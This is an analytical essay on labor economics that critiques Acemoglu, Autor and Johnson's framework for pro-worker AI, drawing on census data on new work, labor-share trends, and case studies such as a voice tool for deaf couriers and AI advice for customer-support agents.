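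The choice of example probably explains the disagreement. An electric cable stripper works only when an electrician uses it. In the formal model, where either a person or a machine does each task, a better stripper makes the electrician more productive, so it counts as a labor-augmenting tool, and its effect on wages is ambiguous. The inventory software works by itself. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say that the two kinds of augmentation are "not fundamentally distinct" for their purposes, but in the chapter one tends to lower the wages of the workers most directly affected and the other raises everyone's.

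Better machines still wouldn't meet the definition of pro-worker technology, since they don't expand what anybody can do. But they are a problem for the paper's claim that only new tasks can be relied on to raise the value of human work. In the paper's framework, machines that improve at their existing tasks also raise that value, as long as the improvement stays within those tasks. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge in an endnote that machines that got better at everything would start to take over tasks from people, and the effects would then resemble automation.

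### Screenwriters and word processors

According to the table, automation makes existing expertise obsolete. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson qualify this with an example they credit to the economist Anna Salomons. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated retyping and much of the editing, but they resisted AI, which was one of the issues in the 2023 Writers Guild strike (pay from streaming was another). Studios pay screenwriters for knowing how to construct a story. Word processors left that knowledge as scarce as before, but AI might turn it into a cheap commodity.

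Both technologies count as automation, so a single row in the table cannot be right for both. The effect on wages depends on whether the machine takes over the expert part of the job or the rest, as Autor and Thompson found when they compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks. There is some early evidence of the same pattern with AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) of job postings in 39 countries. In jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI, the launch of ChatGPT predicted higher advertised wages over the following two and a half years. The increase was small, though, and advertised wages don't show what happened to people who are no longer being hired.

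The word processor was good for screenwriters, for whom typing is a chore that gets in the way of the real work, but bad for typists, for whom typing is the real work. Autor and Thompson make the general point that a task can be relatively expert in one occupation and inexpert in another, so the same software can replace experts in one occupation and help them in another. Any judgment of a technology therefore has to specify an occupation, and "not pro-worker" doesn't describe the word processor very well.

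### Ride-hailing: leveling, then automation

Ride-hailing apps opened taxi driving to almost any adult with a car and a smartphone. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect driverless services such as Waymo and Zoox to be safer, more convenient and perhaps cheaper, but they warn that the technology could put drivers out of work.

The Hamilton Project version puts the growth in the number of drivers between 2000 and 2018 at 60 percent, which is almost certainly a mistake. Acemoglu and colleagues write "around 170 percent" in the NBER version, and that figure matches their endnote.

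The mistake matters because an occupation whose total pay more than doubles is an awkward example of a technology that fails workers, even though drivers' earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. If the number of drivers had grown by 60 percent, the occupation's total earnings, measured against that average, would have risen by just under a third. The number grew by 170 percent, so total earnings rose by about 120 percent. This calculation leaves out what the new drivers would have earned elsewhere, so it does not show how much they gained.

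The established drivers' losses are harder to estimate. The earnings figures are annual, so they also fall when more people drive part-time. Uber carried its first passengers in 2010, so the apps were absent for about half the period. The survey behind the figures also probably misses many people who drive on the side, since another estimate in the endnotes puts US gig workers in 2018 at slightly more than 2 million, nearly all in ride-hailing and delivery. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say only that the apps "likely" explain both trends. They add that people took up this work despite its low pay and insecurity, which suggests they preferred it to their alternatives.

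In the task model, leveling and automation differ in who gets the money that displaced workers lose. If a newcomer replaces an established driver, a person still does the task, and the driver's lost pay goes to the newcomer, the passenger or the company that runs the app. With a self-driving car, people no longer do the task, *s* falls, and the pay for it goes to the car's owner.

The line between automation and leveling is less clear than the table suggests, however. Ride-hailing leveled the expertise of taxi drivers largely because software had automated the most expert part of their job, finding the way. That left driving, which most adults can do. The pulse oximeter also does a job that lab technicians used to do. Much of what Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call leveling seems to be automation of the expert part of a job, with a person still needed for the rest.

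This affects their verdicts. They call the Aviation Maintenance Automator, a hard hat that guides an untrained person through aircraft repairs, a "pure automation tool" and therefore not pro-worker. But at the stage they describe, people still do the repairs and need less training to do them. That fits their definition of leveling, which they rate as ambiguous. "Automation" is a fair label if one goes by the developers' long-term goal of a robot, but by the same reasoning ride-hailing would have counted as automation once its companies began to plan for driverless cars.

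### Do new tasks create only winners?

In discussing the aviation tools, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say that few technologies create only winners or only losers. On the next page they write that new task creation "creates only winners". The two statements are compatible if the second is about a pure type that rarely occurs in practice, and they say that most real technologies combine several categories. But their framework doesn't quite support the second statement even for the pure type.

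In the earlier example of a hundred tasks, engineers might do 30 of the human tasks and clerks the other 30. If a new technology creates six more tasks for engineers, bringing the total to 106, and output rises by 3 percent, the engineers' share of income rises from 30 to 34 percent and their wages rise by 16.6 percent. The clerks still do the same 30 tasks, but their share of income falls to 28.3 percent and their wages fall by 2.8 percent. In the equations of the 2025 chapter, a group that gets no new tasks gains only if output grows faster than the number of tasks. If the new tasks replaced machine tasks instead of adding to the total, the clerks' wages would rise by 3 percent.

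Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo are more careful on this point. They write that new tasks "tend to" raise the real wages of all groups, but they prove only that the average real wage rises and that the groups who receive the tasks gain. New products compete with old ones for customers' money, so people who made their living from the old ones can lose a lot. British railways created many skilled jobs, but stagecoach drivers did not benefit. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also concede that new tasks may not go to the workers whom automation displaces.

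The paper also uses the word "new" selectively. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Some of these occupations were new, but the work needed little scarce expertise, so it paid poorly. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson therefore classify it as closer to "more work" than to "new work". This makes sense, since new work pays a premium only where its expertise is scarce, as the MIT Stone Center also stresses in *What makes new work different from more work?* But if badly paid new jobs don't count as new work, then the claim that new work raises the value of expertise is partly true by definition.

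The 2025 chapter defines new tasks more broadly and includes ride-hailing and delivery jobs among its examples. Ride-hailing thus illustrates the most worker-friendly kind of technology in the chapter, while the essay uses it as an example of technology that is not pro-worker, even though Acemoglu is an author of both works and they appeared within months of each other. The chapter's definition requires only that technology create a new role for people, whereas the essay's also requires that the role need expertise few people have. Both definitions are reasonable, but a result proved for new tasks in the chapter's sense does not automatically apply to the essay's narrower one.

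### Tools that fit several categories

Most tools do several of these things at once. The AMT Assistant, the hypothetical software for trained aircraft technicians, fills in paperwork (automation), speeds up ordinary diagnoses (labor augmentation), lets junior technicians do work that senior ones used to do (leveling), and helps the senior ones with faults that nobody could handle before (new tasks). Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give no rule for weighing these effects against one another.

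Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are also not entirely consistent about how much of a tool's effect has to come from new tasks. They write that pro-worker AI, as they define it, *is* a new task-creating technology, but a few pages later they describe workers and technologies as collaborating "in new and in more-sophisticated existing tasks". An existing task that is new only to the person doing it falls under leveling in their own scheme, so the second description would count many tools as pro-worker that the table would rate as ambiguous. Gans raises the same problem with an AI assistant for teachers that they count as pro-worker. It might make teaching more sophisticated, but it might also let more people teach effectively, and nobody can be sure in advance which effect will be larger.

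Dropping the single label and estimating the effects for each group would probably be more workable. Once the AMT Assistant is in use, its records can show how much of that use goes to repairs that were impossible before, and airlines' staffing data can show how many junior technicians move into senior work. The estimates would also need to include how much more maintenance airlines buy when it gets cheaper, which depends on the price elasticity of demand and is outside the inventor's control.

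## New work: how much there has been and who got it

In the model with a hundred tasks, automation lowers labor's share of income and new tasks raise it, so whether the share rises or falls over time depends on which happens faster. Acemoglu and colleagues use this to explain why labor's share in the United States and similar countries rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century, even though machines had been taking over human work since the late 1700s. They think the creation of new expert tasks was "by far the largest factor" that offset automation.

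They support this with a comparison of rich and poor countries. If automation alone determined labor's share of income, that share should be smaller in rich countries, which have far more machines. In 2020 it was 60.5 percent in Northern America and 58 percent in Europe, against 51.8 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 43.4 percent in Northern Africa. But in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, which includes Japan and South Korea, it was 51.9 percent, practically the same as in sub-Saharan Africa. Poor countries also have many self-employed farmers and traders, and statisticians have to guess how much of their income is pay for work. The comparison is evidence against a simple rule that more machines mean a smaller share for labor, but it is weak evidence that new tasks have kept labor's share up in rich countries.

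### The weavers

The essay's main historical case is the British textile industry. The spinning jenny and the water frame let fewer workers spin more cotton. Cheaper yarn at first increased the demand for weavers, but after 1815 factories quickly wiped out the handloom workshops too. Weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century. The mills mostly hired children and unmarried women, and paid them little because almost anyone could do the work.

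Wages and labor's share eventually recovered. Acemoglu and colleagues credit new occupations, including technical jobs in manufacturing, better-paid jobs on the railways, and clerical and accounting work. They accept that automation also helped workers indirectly, since somebody had to design, install and maintain the machines, but cite evidence from the United States after 1945 that such effects were fairly small. The distinction between these effects and new occupations is a bit artificial, because maintaining a power loom was itself a new expert task.

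New occupations accompanied the recovery in this case, but it's unclear how much of the recovery they caused, since British workers also gained unions and the vote over the same century. Large-scale railway building began only in the 1830s, which was late for a weaver who had lost their livelihood after 1815.

### Counting new job titles

The evidence for the 20th century is much better. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, traced new work through the US Census Bureau's internal index of roughly 30,000 job titles. People describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks use the index to code the answers. When an unfamiliar title keeps turning up, the clerks tell their managers, who add it if it is distinct and common enough. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions to find the new titles, such as airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor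 in 1970 and wind turbine technician in 2010. They excluded rewordings of existing titles, such as "software applications developer" for "software developer".

The Census Bureau does not record how many people hold each job title, so the number has to be estimated. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation are new, 5 percent of its workers are assumed to do new work. By this estimate, about 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 held titles added since 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

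Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write that more than six in ten workers are in specialties that "did not yet exist in 1940". This overstates the finding, because a job title enters the index when it becomes common, which can be long after people start doing the job. Tattooers entered the index in 1950 and sommeliers in 2010.

The 60 percent is probably also too high. The same four economists made a new estimate in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), the paper behind the MIT Stone Center summary of that name. This time they used confidential survey answers from 2011 to 2023, which let them match each person's own job description to the index. They found that 18.3 percent of workers were in jobs introduced since 1970, compared with about one in three under the older method.

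If the 60 percent were too high by the same proportion, the true figure would be about a third. The error is probably smaller for older titles, because workers have had more time to move into those jobs. The direct count is also conservative, because the researchers required a closer match to count a job as new. So new work is clearly a large part of employment, but it may not be the majority. Autor co-wrote the essay and both studies, and the essay gives only the larger figure.

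### Where new titles come from

Autor and colleagues also studied what produces new work. They compared the text of every US utility patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's job titles, which stood for what the occupation produces, and with task descriptions from a Labor Department dictionary, which stood for what its workers do. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled the titles and as automation if it resembled the tasks. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails was augmentation for nail technicians, while a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing was automation for mail handlers. Augmentation in this sense is closer to the essay's new task creation than to its labor-augmenting tools. The same patent could also affect different occupations in different ways, as when a method for storing confidential information augmented computer scientists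 and automated the work of billing clerks.

Occupations with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained new titles about 2 percent faster over a decade. Automation patents made no clear difference to new titles. To better estimate the causal effect on employment, the researchers used only the variation in patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. By this estimate, 10 percent more augmentation patents raised an occupation's employment by 0.36 percent over a decade, and 10 percent more automation patents lowered it by 0.42 percent. Some occupations have dozens of linked patents and others thousands, so these small effects can add up to large differences between occupations.

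This is good evidence that the two kinds of technology push in opposite directions, but the study does not estimate their effects on labor's share. It compares occupations within industries, so one occupation's gain may be another's loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo did study labor's share in a 2019 paper, but, as Autor and colleagues note, they inferred the appearance of new work partly from changes in that share, so their measure cannot independently show that new work caused those changes. The claim about labor's share, "by far the largest factor", is therefore a reasonable guess that nobody has really tested.

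New work also comes from sources other than technology. Import competition from China slowed the appearance of new titles in the occupations it hit, while demographic change sped it up in personal services, where few augmenting patents appeared. For the follow-up paper, the economists had a language model sort new titles into those linked to technology, such as database administrator, and others, such as drama therapist and conference planner. A third of the people in new work held technology-linked titles in 2011–2023, down from 46 percent in 1950. About 6 percent of all workers were therefore in technology-linked jobs introduced since 1970.

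The 6 percent figure seems more relevant than the 60 percent figure to an argument about technology that creates tasks. It leaves out technology's indirect contribution, since a society made richer by machines can afford more drama therapists. But in the essay's framework, the credit goes to new tasks that technology creates directly, and by this count there have been rather few.

Governments can also create new work without trying. During the Second World War the US government financed large manufacturing plants, and the sequel compares counties that got one with similar counties that didn't. The two groups had similar shares of workers in new jobs in 1940, but by 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants. The average for all workers was 7.2 percent. Nearly all the extra new work was technology-linked, and people who already lived in those counties got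 a good part of it.

### Who got it

Between 1940 and 1980, new work was spread across occupations in much the same proportions as existing work. Factories needed people to run numerically controlled machine tools, and offices needed stenographers and Dictaphone operators. After 1980, the amount of new work appearing in production, construction, transportation and clerical jobs fell sharply. Autor and colleagues found that new work for college graduates moved into the professions, while new work for people without a college education moved mostly into low-paid personal and health services.

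The direct count shows the same shift. In 1950 more than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs, and in the recent data more than four in ten had professional or managerial ones. Even within the same occupation, industry and county, workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than high school graduates.

Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the workers without a college education whom automation displaced mostly did not get the new work. New tasks may have kept up the average value of human work, but that did not replace the income of a machinist who lost a job in 1985.

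### What new work pays

Few people have had time to learn a new kind of job, so if pay depends on scarcity, new work should pay more. In their follow-up paper, Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller compared the annual earnings of people in new and existing work, measuring the differences in log points (roughly percent).

| Whom they compared | 2011–2023 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 15.6 | 9.0 |
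| Workers in the same detailed occupation | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| The same, technology-linked new work only | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| The same, other new work only | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the raw pay gap arises because new titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Among similar people in the same occupation, those with new kinds of jobs earn only about 2 percent more. One might expect a larger difference from the paper's account, in which novel expertise is what makes human work valuable. But the comparison may be too strict, because controlling for occupation removes the gain when a whole occupation is new and well paid.

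The pay advantage also seems to fade as jobs age. In the 2011–2023 data, jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 paid 4.7 log points more than comparable jobs that already existed in 1970. Jobs from the two decades before that paid 1.6 log points more, and jobs from the 1970s paid 0.8 less. Among technology-linked jobs, the newest had a larger advantage of 9.1 log points, but those from the 1970s had none. In their conclusion, the economists call the premium for technology-linked work "more durable", which seems to conflict with their own remark that it decays more steeply. Fading is the likelier explanation for the differences, because the same pattern appears in both kinds of new work, though the newest jobs might have paid well at any age.

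People who did new work in 1940 still earned about 1 percent more in 1950 than otherwise similar workers. They may have learned something valuable, or they may have been more capable from the start.

### The fall in labor's share

The essay cites the fall in labor's share of income between 1981 and 2016 as evidence that automation has recently outpaced new work. The share fell steeply in US manufacturing and less steeply, from 58 to 52 percent, in the economy as a whole. The figures come from a 2026 book by Acemoglu.

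Official quarterly data on nonfarm businesses put most of the decline in labor's share later, after 2000. The share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and was still 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). So it fell by about 2 points in the four decades before 2000 and by 11 in the 26 years after. The share had also dipped in the early 1980s and early 1990s, but it recovered both times (Conversable Economist, *declining labor share measurement and causes*, 2024).

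Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson date the decline to the past two decades in one passage and the past four in another. The difference matters because computers were already automating office work in the 1980s and 1990s. Anyone who attributes the decline to automation has to explain why the share recovered in the late 1990s.

Part of the decline in labor's share may come from how self-employed people's income is counted. A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and statisticians have to decide how to split it. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* reports an estimate by Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin that a third of the apparent decline came from how the official series splits this income. That estimate predates the latest fall. The 2026 post *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* by econjared argues that the decline is real even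 after such corrections. It adds that labor's share has fallen during a period of low unemployment, when workers can usually push for higher pay.

Economists disagree more about the causes. Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, finds that the labor share has also fallen in other countries and in various industries. He discusses rising markups (the gap between prices and costs), more concentrated markets and globalization as possible causes, alongside technology. GDN Online also lists weaker unions. According to the sequel, studies of firms and industries link new technology to a lower labor share in many settings, with some prominent counterexamples.

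The task model's simple link between labor's share and the fraction of tasks that people do holds only if competition eliminates excess profits. If firms gain the power to charge more, or workers lose bargaining power, labor's share falls even if people and machines keep doing the same tasks. A shortage of new tasks would not explain that decline.

The counts of new work raise a similar doubt. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers were in jobs that had emerged in the previous two decades. Recently, 18.3 percent were in jobs that had emerged in roughly the previous five, which is almost the same rate per decade. The researchers warn against reading much into this comparison, since employment in a new job doesn't grow at a steady rate. Still, the counts don't show that new work became scarce while labor's share was falling.

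Automation may instead have become more damaging. Autor and colleagues estimate that 10 percent more automation patents lowered an occupation's employment over a decade by 0.28 percent in 1940–1980 and by 0.51 percent in 1980–2018. The boost from augmentation fell from 0.52 to 0.28 percent. These changes would fit the essay's argument, but the estimates for the earlier period are very imprecise, and the researchers call their measures "too novel" for firm conclusions about acceleration.

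### Will people get the next new tasks?

Neither count of new titles can show what recent AI has created. The census index that both studies use ends in 2018, so anyone with a job that emerged later counts as doing old work. The index also adds new titles slowly. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" got its entry only in 1950. "Artificial intelligence specialist" has been there since 2000, long before systems like ChatGPT. In 2024 Autor and colleagues left open whether AI would mainly automate or also create new specialties. Their 2026 study does not settle the question, but it suggests a quicker way to find new specialties, by looking in people's own descriptions of their jobs. The essay's claim that AI can create many new expert tasks therefore rests on examples and on what earlier technologies did.

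The precedent may not hold. In the sequel, Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller consider a possibility raised by the economist Daniel Susskind, that machines keep taking over tasks until labor's share approaches zero. They reply that this does not match the past, because labor's share has risen as well as fallen and the variety of human work has grown. But their reply works only if people, not machines, keep getting the new tasks.

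Their data cannot test that condition, because a task that a machine does from the first day never becomes a job title. For example, filtering spam became necessary only with email, and software has done nearly all of it. Autor and colleagues acknowledge in *New Frontiers* that automation may well create new tasks for machines, which they cannot measure. They assume in their theoretical model that augmentation creates tasks for people.

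People used to get most new tasks because somebody had to understand a task and break it into fixed steps before an engineer could build a machine for it. In the meantime, people did the work. AI may shorten or remove that head start. Acemoglu and colleagues count AI's ability to improvise in its favor as an adviser, but that ability would also let it take on an unfamiliar task without a person doing it first.

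People would still have some advantages, because a truly new task gives an AI system few examples to learn from, some work must be done by hand, and some customers want to deal with a person. That last preference probably protects drama therapists more than database administrators. Unfortunately, new work without a link to technology also pays almost no premium. If AI leaves mainly such jobs to people, new work could continue to appear without adding much to the value of expertise.

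New jobs might also stay new for less time. The premium in the census data lasted perhaps two or three decades, while other people slowly learned the work. Better training tools would speed up that learning. Automation can also arrive early. According to the essay, it already threatens many of the Amazon warehouse and delivery jobs created since 2000.

Acemoglu (2026) argues in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* that four decades of digital technology increased inequality and polarized the job market, and that AI will do the same unless society redirects it. New work kept appearing throughout those decades, so on this view the amount of new work matters less than what kind it is and who can get it.

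## AI as a collaborator: the paper's examples and the experiments

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that recent AI can create expert work for people. They give five examples of tools that help workers and explain why they think helping workers will often succeed where replacing them fails.

### How good an adviser has to be

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that a tool must be nearly flawless if it works alone, but not if it advises someone. No one would accept a spreadsheet that invents numbers, or an AI-run vending machine like the real one that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. A stethoscope is far from infallible but still improves a doctor's diagnosis, because the doctor supplies the knowledge.

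The claim about automation is too strong. An automated system only has to be good enough for its price, and the people it replaces make mistakes too. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson themselves think AI will probably automate many core roles in customer service, translation, coding and even medical diagnosis.

The claim about advice is more convincing, but it depends on whether the user notices when the advice is wrong. Suppose a technician diagnoses 80 percent of faults correctly, a tool diagnoses 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 56 percent of cases, only the technician in 24 percent and only the tool in 14 percent. If the technician picks the right answer in a fraction *r* of the cases where exactly one of them has it, the share of correct diagnoses is

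0.56 + 0.38*r*.

With perfect judgment, the technician and the tool together reach 94 percent. If *r* is below 0.63, the technician would do better to ignore the tool. A novice who gets only half of the faults right can reach 70 percent by always following it. A fallible tool can therefore help both an expert who knows when to overrule it and a beginner who doesn't, but only the expert's gain depends on expertise.

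### Electricians, custodians, teachers and patent examiners

Schneider Electric, a global electrical company, built an assistant for its engineers and for electricians in the field. A worker uploads pictures of the faulty equipment, and a language model compares them with a large database of earlier problems and suggests what to try next. Engineers with graduate degrees used to go through factories' sensor data and help tickets by hand, write maintenance reports and translate them for the client. The tool now drafts and translates the reports, which reportedly take half as long to produce.

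That figure comes from the company and concerns paperwork. It doesn't show that electricians can now repair faults they couldn't repair before, which would count as a new task. Acemoglu and colleagues have no wage data for the tool. They expect demand for electricians and engineers to rise, but admit that the supply of people who can do the work might rise as well. They call the tool likely to be pro-worker because "it makes worker expertise more effective". In their own table that is labor augmentation, whose effect on pay is ambiguous. Experienced electricians also documented most of the problems in the tool's database, which is awkward because Acemoglu and colleagues later warn that workers whose expertise trains an AI system may be training their own replacement.

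The Empowerment Companion is an assistant for custodians, developed by a start-up and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It turns work orders into prompts for each worker and repeats them as needed. For a stubborn grease stain, it might recommend a cleaning product and show a video of the technique. It then uses computer vision to check whether the result meets the contract, and sends the worker back if it doesn't.

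The essay calls this tool "potentially pro-worker" and gives no results for it. The tool may well help people keep jobs they would otherwise struggle with, but it does so by letting them do existing work with less training and supervision. That is leveling, plus some automation of the supervisor's job. The tool also closely resembles the Aviation Maintenance Automator, the hypothetical hard hat that the authors reject as pure automation. Perhaps the best reason to treat the two differently is that cleaning earns little premium for expertise, so custodians have less to lose than aircraft technicians.

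The Teacher's AI-Aid does not exist yet. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their examples as being "in the field, either as prototypes or as fully deployed tools", but an endnote says that they and other experts are still developing the tool with several small technology companies and nonprofits. They want to evaluate it first in a large Indian state and later in Kenya and Nigeria. They are therefore judging their own design before anyone can know how well it works.

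The planned tool would analyze short quizzes, live images and other input from the classroom to work out what each student finds difficult. It would then suggest how to split the class into groups and offer lesson plans for each. Teachers could ignore the suggestions. Good teachers already do some of this when they have time, so the tool may help teachers do an old task better rather than create a new one. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think schools might eventually want more teachers to work with the small groups. That is plausible, though it would depend on school budgets at least as much as on the software.

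Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office have to find earlier inventions that resemble the one in an application. They used to search by keywords and fixed criteria, and could spend a whole day sifting through thousands of documents for one application. The office began adding AI to its search software in 2021. A feature called More Like This, which the office developed with Accenture Federal Services, finds documents similar to one the examiner has already marked as relevant, even if they use different terms. It returns results in seconds, while the old search tool took hours.

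By June 2024, almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one of the AI search features. This shows that examiners find the features worth trying, but not that examiners make better decisions or that their judgment has become more valuable. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's answer is a "tentative" yes if examiners use the time saved for deeper comparisons that were not feasible before. If examiners only do the same work faster, the tool may just save labor.

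### The voice tool for deaf couriers

The fifth example is the simplest and has the best evidence. Couriers for Chinese food-delivery platforms often have to phone a customer to get into a locked building. Deaf couriers can't do this without help, so they run late and get more bad ratings, which they are fined for. Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Inclusive Work*, studied a tool that makes the call for them. The courier chooses a standard message or types a new one, such as a request for the door code, and a natural-sounding AI voice reads it to the customer.

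The researchers had detailed data from one of the country's two main platforms, and they used a difference-in-differences design. If *D* is an outcome for deaf or hard-of-hearing couriers and *N* is the same outcome for couriers without disabilities, the estimated effect is

(*D* after − *D* before) − (*N* after − *N* before).

Anything that changed equally for both groups, such as the number of orders, cancels out. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), Chen and Hoffman gave these results:

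| Outcome | Deaf couriers before the tool | How much of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in the last stage of delivery | slower | about three-quarters |
| Very late deliveries | more frequent | all |
| Bad ratings | over 30% more frequent | about two-thirds |
| Hourly pay | 10% lower | about one-third |

Everyone earns the same rate per delivery, so the gap in hourly earnings came mostly from speed. Fines accounted for about one of the ten points. After the tool was introduced, the gap fell to a little under 7 percent. Deaf couriers had always worked longer hours and quit less often than others, and both differences then grew.

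The benefits went mainly to couriers with profound hearing loss, who can't hear even shouted speech, and the gains in speed came mostly in the last stage of delivery, where phone calls matter. One would expect this pattern if the tool caused the improvement, but the end of China's pandemic controls could have produced a similar one. The platform introduced the tool in mid-2022, and China dropped the controls at the end of that year. If the controls had made it harder to enter residential compounds, lifting them would also have helped deaf couriers more than others.

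The essay describes the study differently. Acemoglu and colleagues date the tool to 2024 and write that it completely closed the gap in customer reviews. They cite a 2025 draft, so the estimates may have changed since. Other accounts also differ. Jamison (2026) reports in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities* that the pay gap shrank from 8 to 3 percent. According to Shanghai Daily's *Running the city without sound*, the average delay in the delivery stage fell from 27 seconds to 16.7, which closes 38 percent of that gap rather than three-quarters. The tool very probably helped, but how much is less clear.

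It also left some problems for people to solve. Meituan, another platform, has an AI calling feature too, but Shanghai Daily reports that about a third of issues at its Shanghai station for deaf couriers still need a person to step in. One courier stuck in a crowded mall texted a customer, "Not arrived. Too crowded. Come down." The customer found this rude and filed a complaint, so the station's sign language interpreter had to phone and explain.

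With the voice tool, couriers deliver meals as before and software makes a phone call that some of them could not make, so the tool does not create a new task. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson classify it as pro-worker because it makes skills and expertise more valuable, but they also describe talking to customers as a "trivial, inexpert task" for most couriers. Carrying food doesn't require scarce know-how either. In their own scheme, the tool is closest to leveling. The example is good evidence that AI can remove a barrier for people who are otherwise able to do a job, but not that AI creates demand for new expertise.

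### Amazon Flex and surveillance

Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses some of its delivery drivers through an app called Flex. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that Flex and the Empowerment Companion use similar technology. Yet they would not call Flex pro-worker, because "the difference between these tools is intention rather than technology". The Companion is meant to make custodians more independent, while Flex is apparently meant to control drivers from the center. Acemoglu and colleagues do not know which approach will win. Employers might find the Companion more profitable if they use it the way Amazon uses Flex.

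Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson choose AI surveillance as the opposite of pro-worker technology. They call automation a mixed bag and surveillance "far more pernicious". In Colombia, the call center company Teleperformance has used AI to watch employees through cameras in their homes. The software logs people as idle if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a certain time, and sends managers screenshots of someone eating at the desk or looking at a phone.

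Surveillance can also lower pay. The essay makes this point without numbers, but a hypothetical example shows the logic. Suppose that slacking off is worth $100 to a worker and that the employer catches and dismisses one slacker in ten. The threat of dismissal deters slacking only if losing the job would cost the worker at least $1,000, so the job has to be worth at least that much more than the worker's alternatives. If cameras raise the chance of getting caught to one in two, $200 is enough, and the employer can pay less and still deter slacking.

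Surveillance software does not fit any of the five categories of technological change. Workers' tasks and the expertise they need stay the same. At most, the software automates part of a supervisor's job. The categories describe who does which task, but surveillance changes how the employer and the worker divide the proceeds. A technology can therefore be bad for workers in a way that the paper's main table does not capture.

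The comparison with Flex is a bigger problem for the table. If the same software can be pro-worker in one company and not in another, the table can classify only uses of technology. Acemoglu and colleagues partly accept this when they describe pro-worker AI as a vision for using technology. But intention is a poor test, because outsiders can't observe it and the next manager can change it. A more practical test would be the rules for using a tool, such as whether workers can reject its instructions without penalty and whether managers may use its recordings to cut pay or dismiss people. A public hospital or school could write such rules into its purchase contract.

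These questions matter more as assistance and monitoring are combined in the same device. The Next Web's *China's delivery giants spent a year fighting on price* describes a courier helmet from the Chinese company JD.com with an AI voice assistant and an always-on camera. JD.com promotes it as a safety device, and Meituan and Alibaba have similar ones. In the United States, Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* presents an audit of 500 vendors of AI systems for managing workers. It suggests that automated surveillance has spread from ride-hailing and delivery apps to employers in health care, customer service, logistics and retail.

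Even the employer's intention does not determine how workers experience a system. Many couriers find working under an algorithm oppressive, but deaf couriers feel they are finally treated fairly, according to Sixth Tone's *How China's Deaf Delivery Riders Find a New Life in Gig Work* (2026). The deaf couriers' alternatives are probably worse. The voice tool is part of a system that fines couriers for bad ratings, so some of its benefit is protection from the platform's own penalties.

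### Who gains from AI advice

In the best-known field study of AI advice, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents (a figure from the 2023 literature review *Empowering Business Transformation*) while a company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with access solved about 14 percent more problems per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best gained little. The assistant seems to have passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. In the essay's terms, this is leveling. The study used an early model that is now mostly of historical interest.

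*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week randomized trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. It involved 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, who answered customers' questions about matters such as refunds and exchanges. About half of them got an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

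On average the effects were small. Agents with access identified the problem 7.9 percent faster and finished chats 1.1 percent faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. The assistant gave agents no new powers to settle a complaint, so this is not very surprising. The differences between agents were much larger:

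| Agents, by earlier customer ratings | Change in rating (scale of 1 to 5) | Change in share of dissatisfied customers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 points |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | −5.1 points |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | −2.1 points |
| Fourth fifth | no clear change | no clear change |
| Top fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 points |

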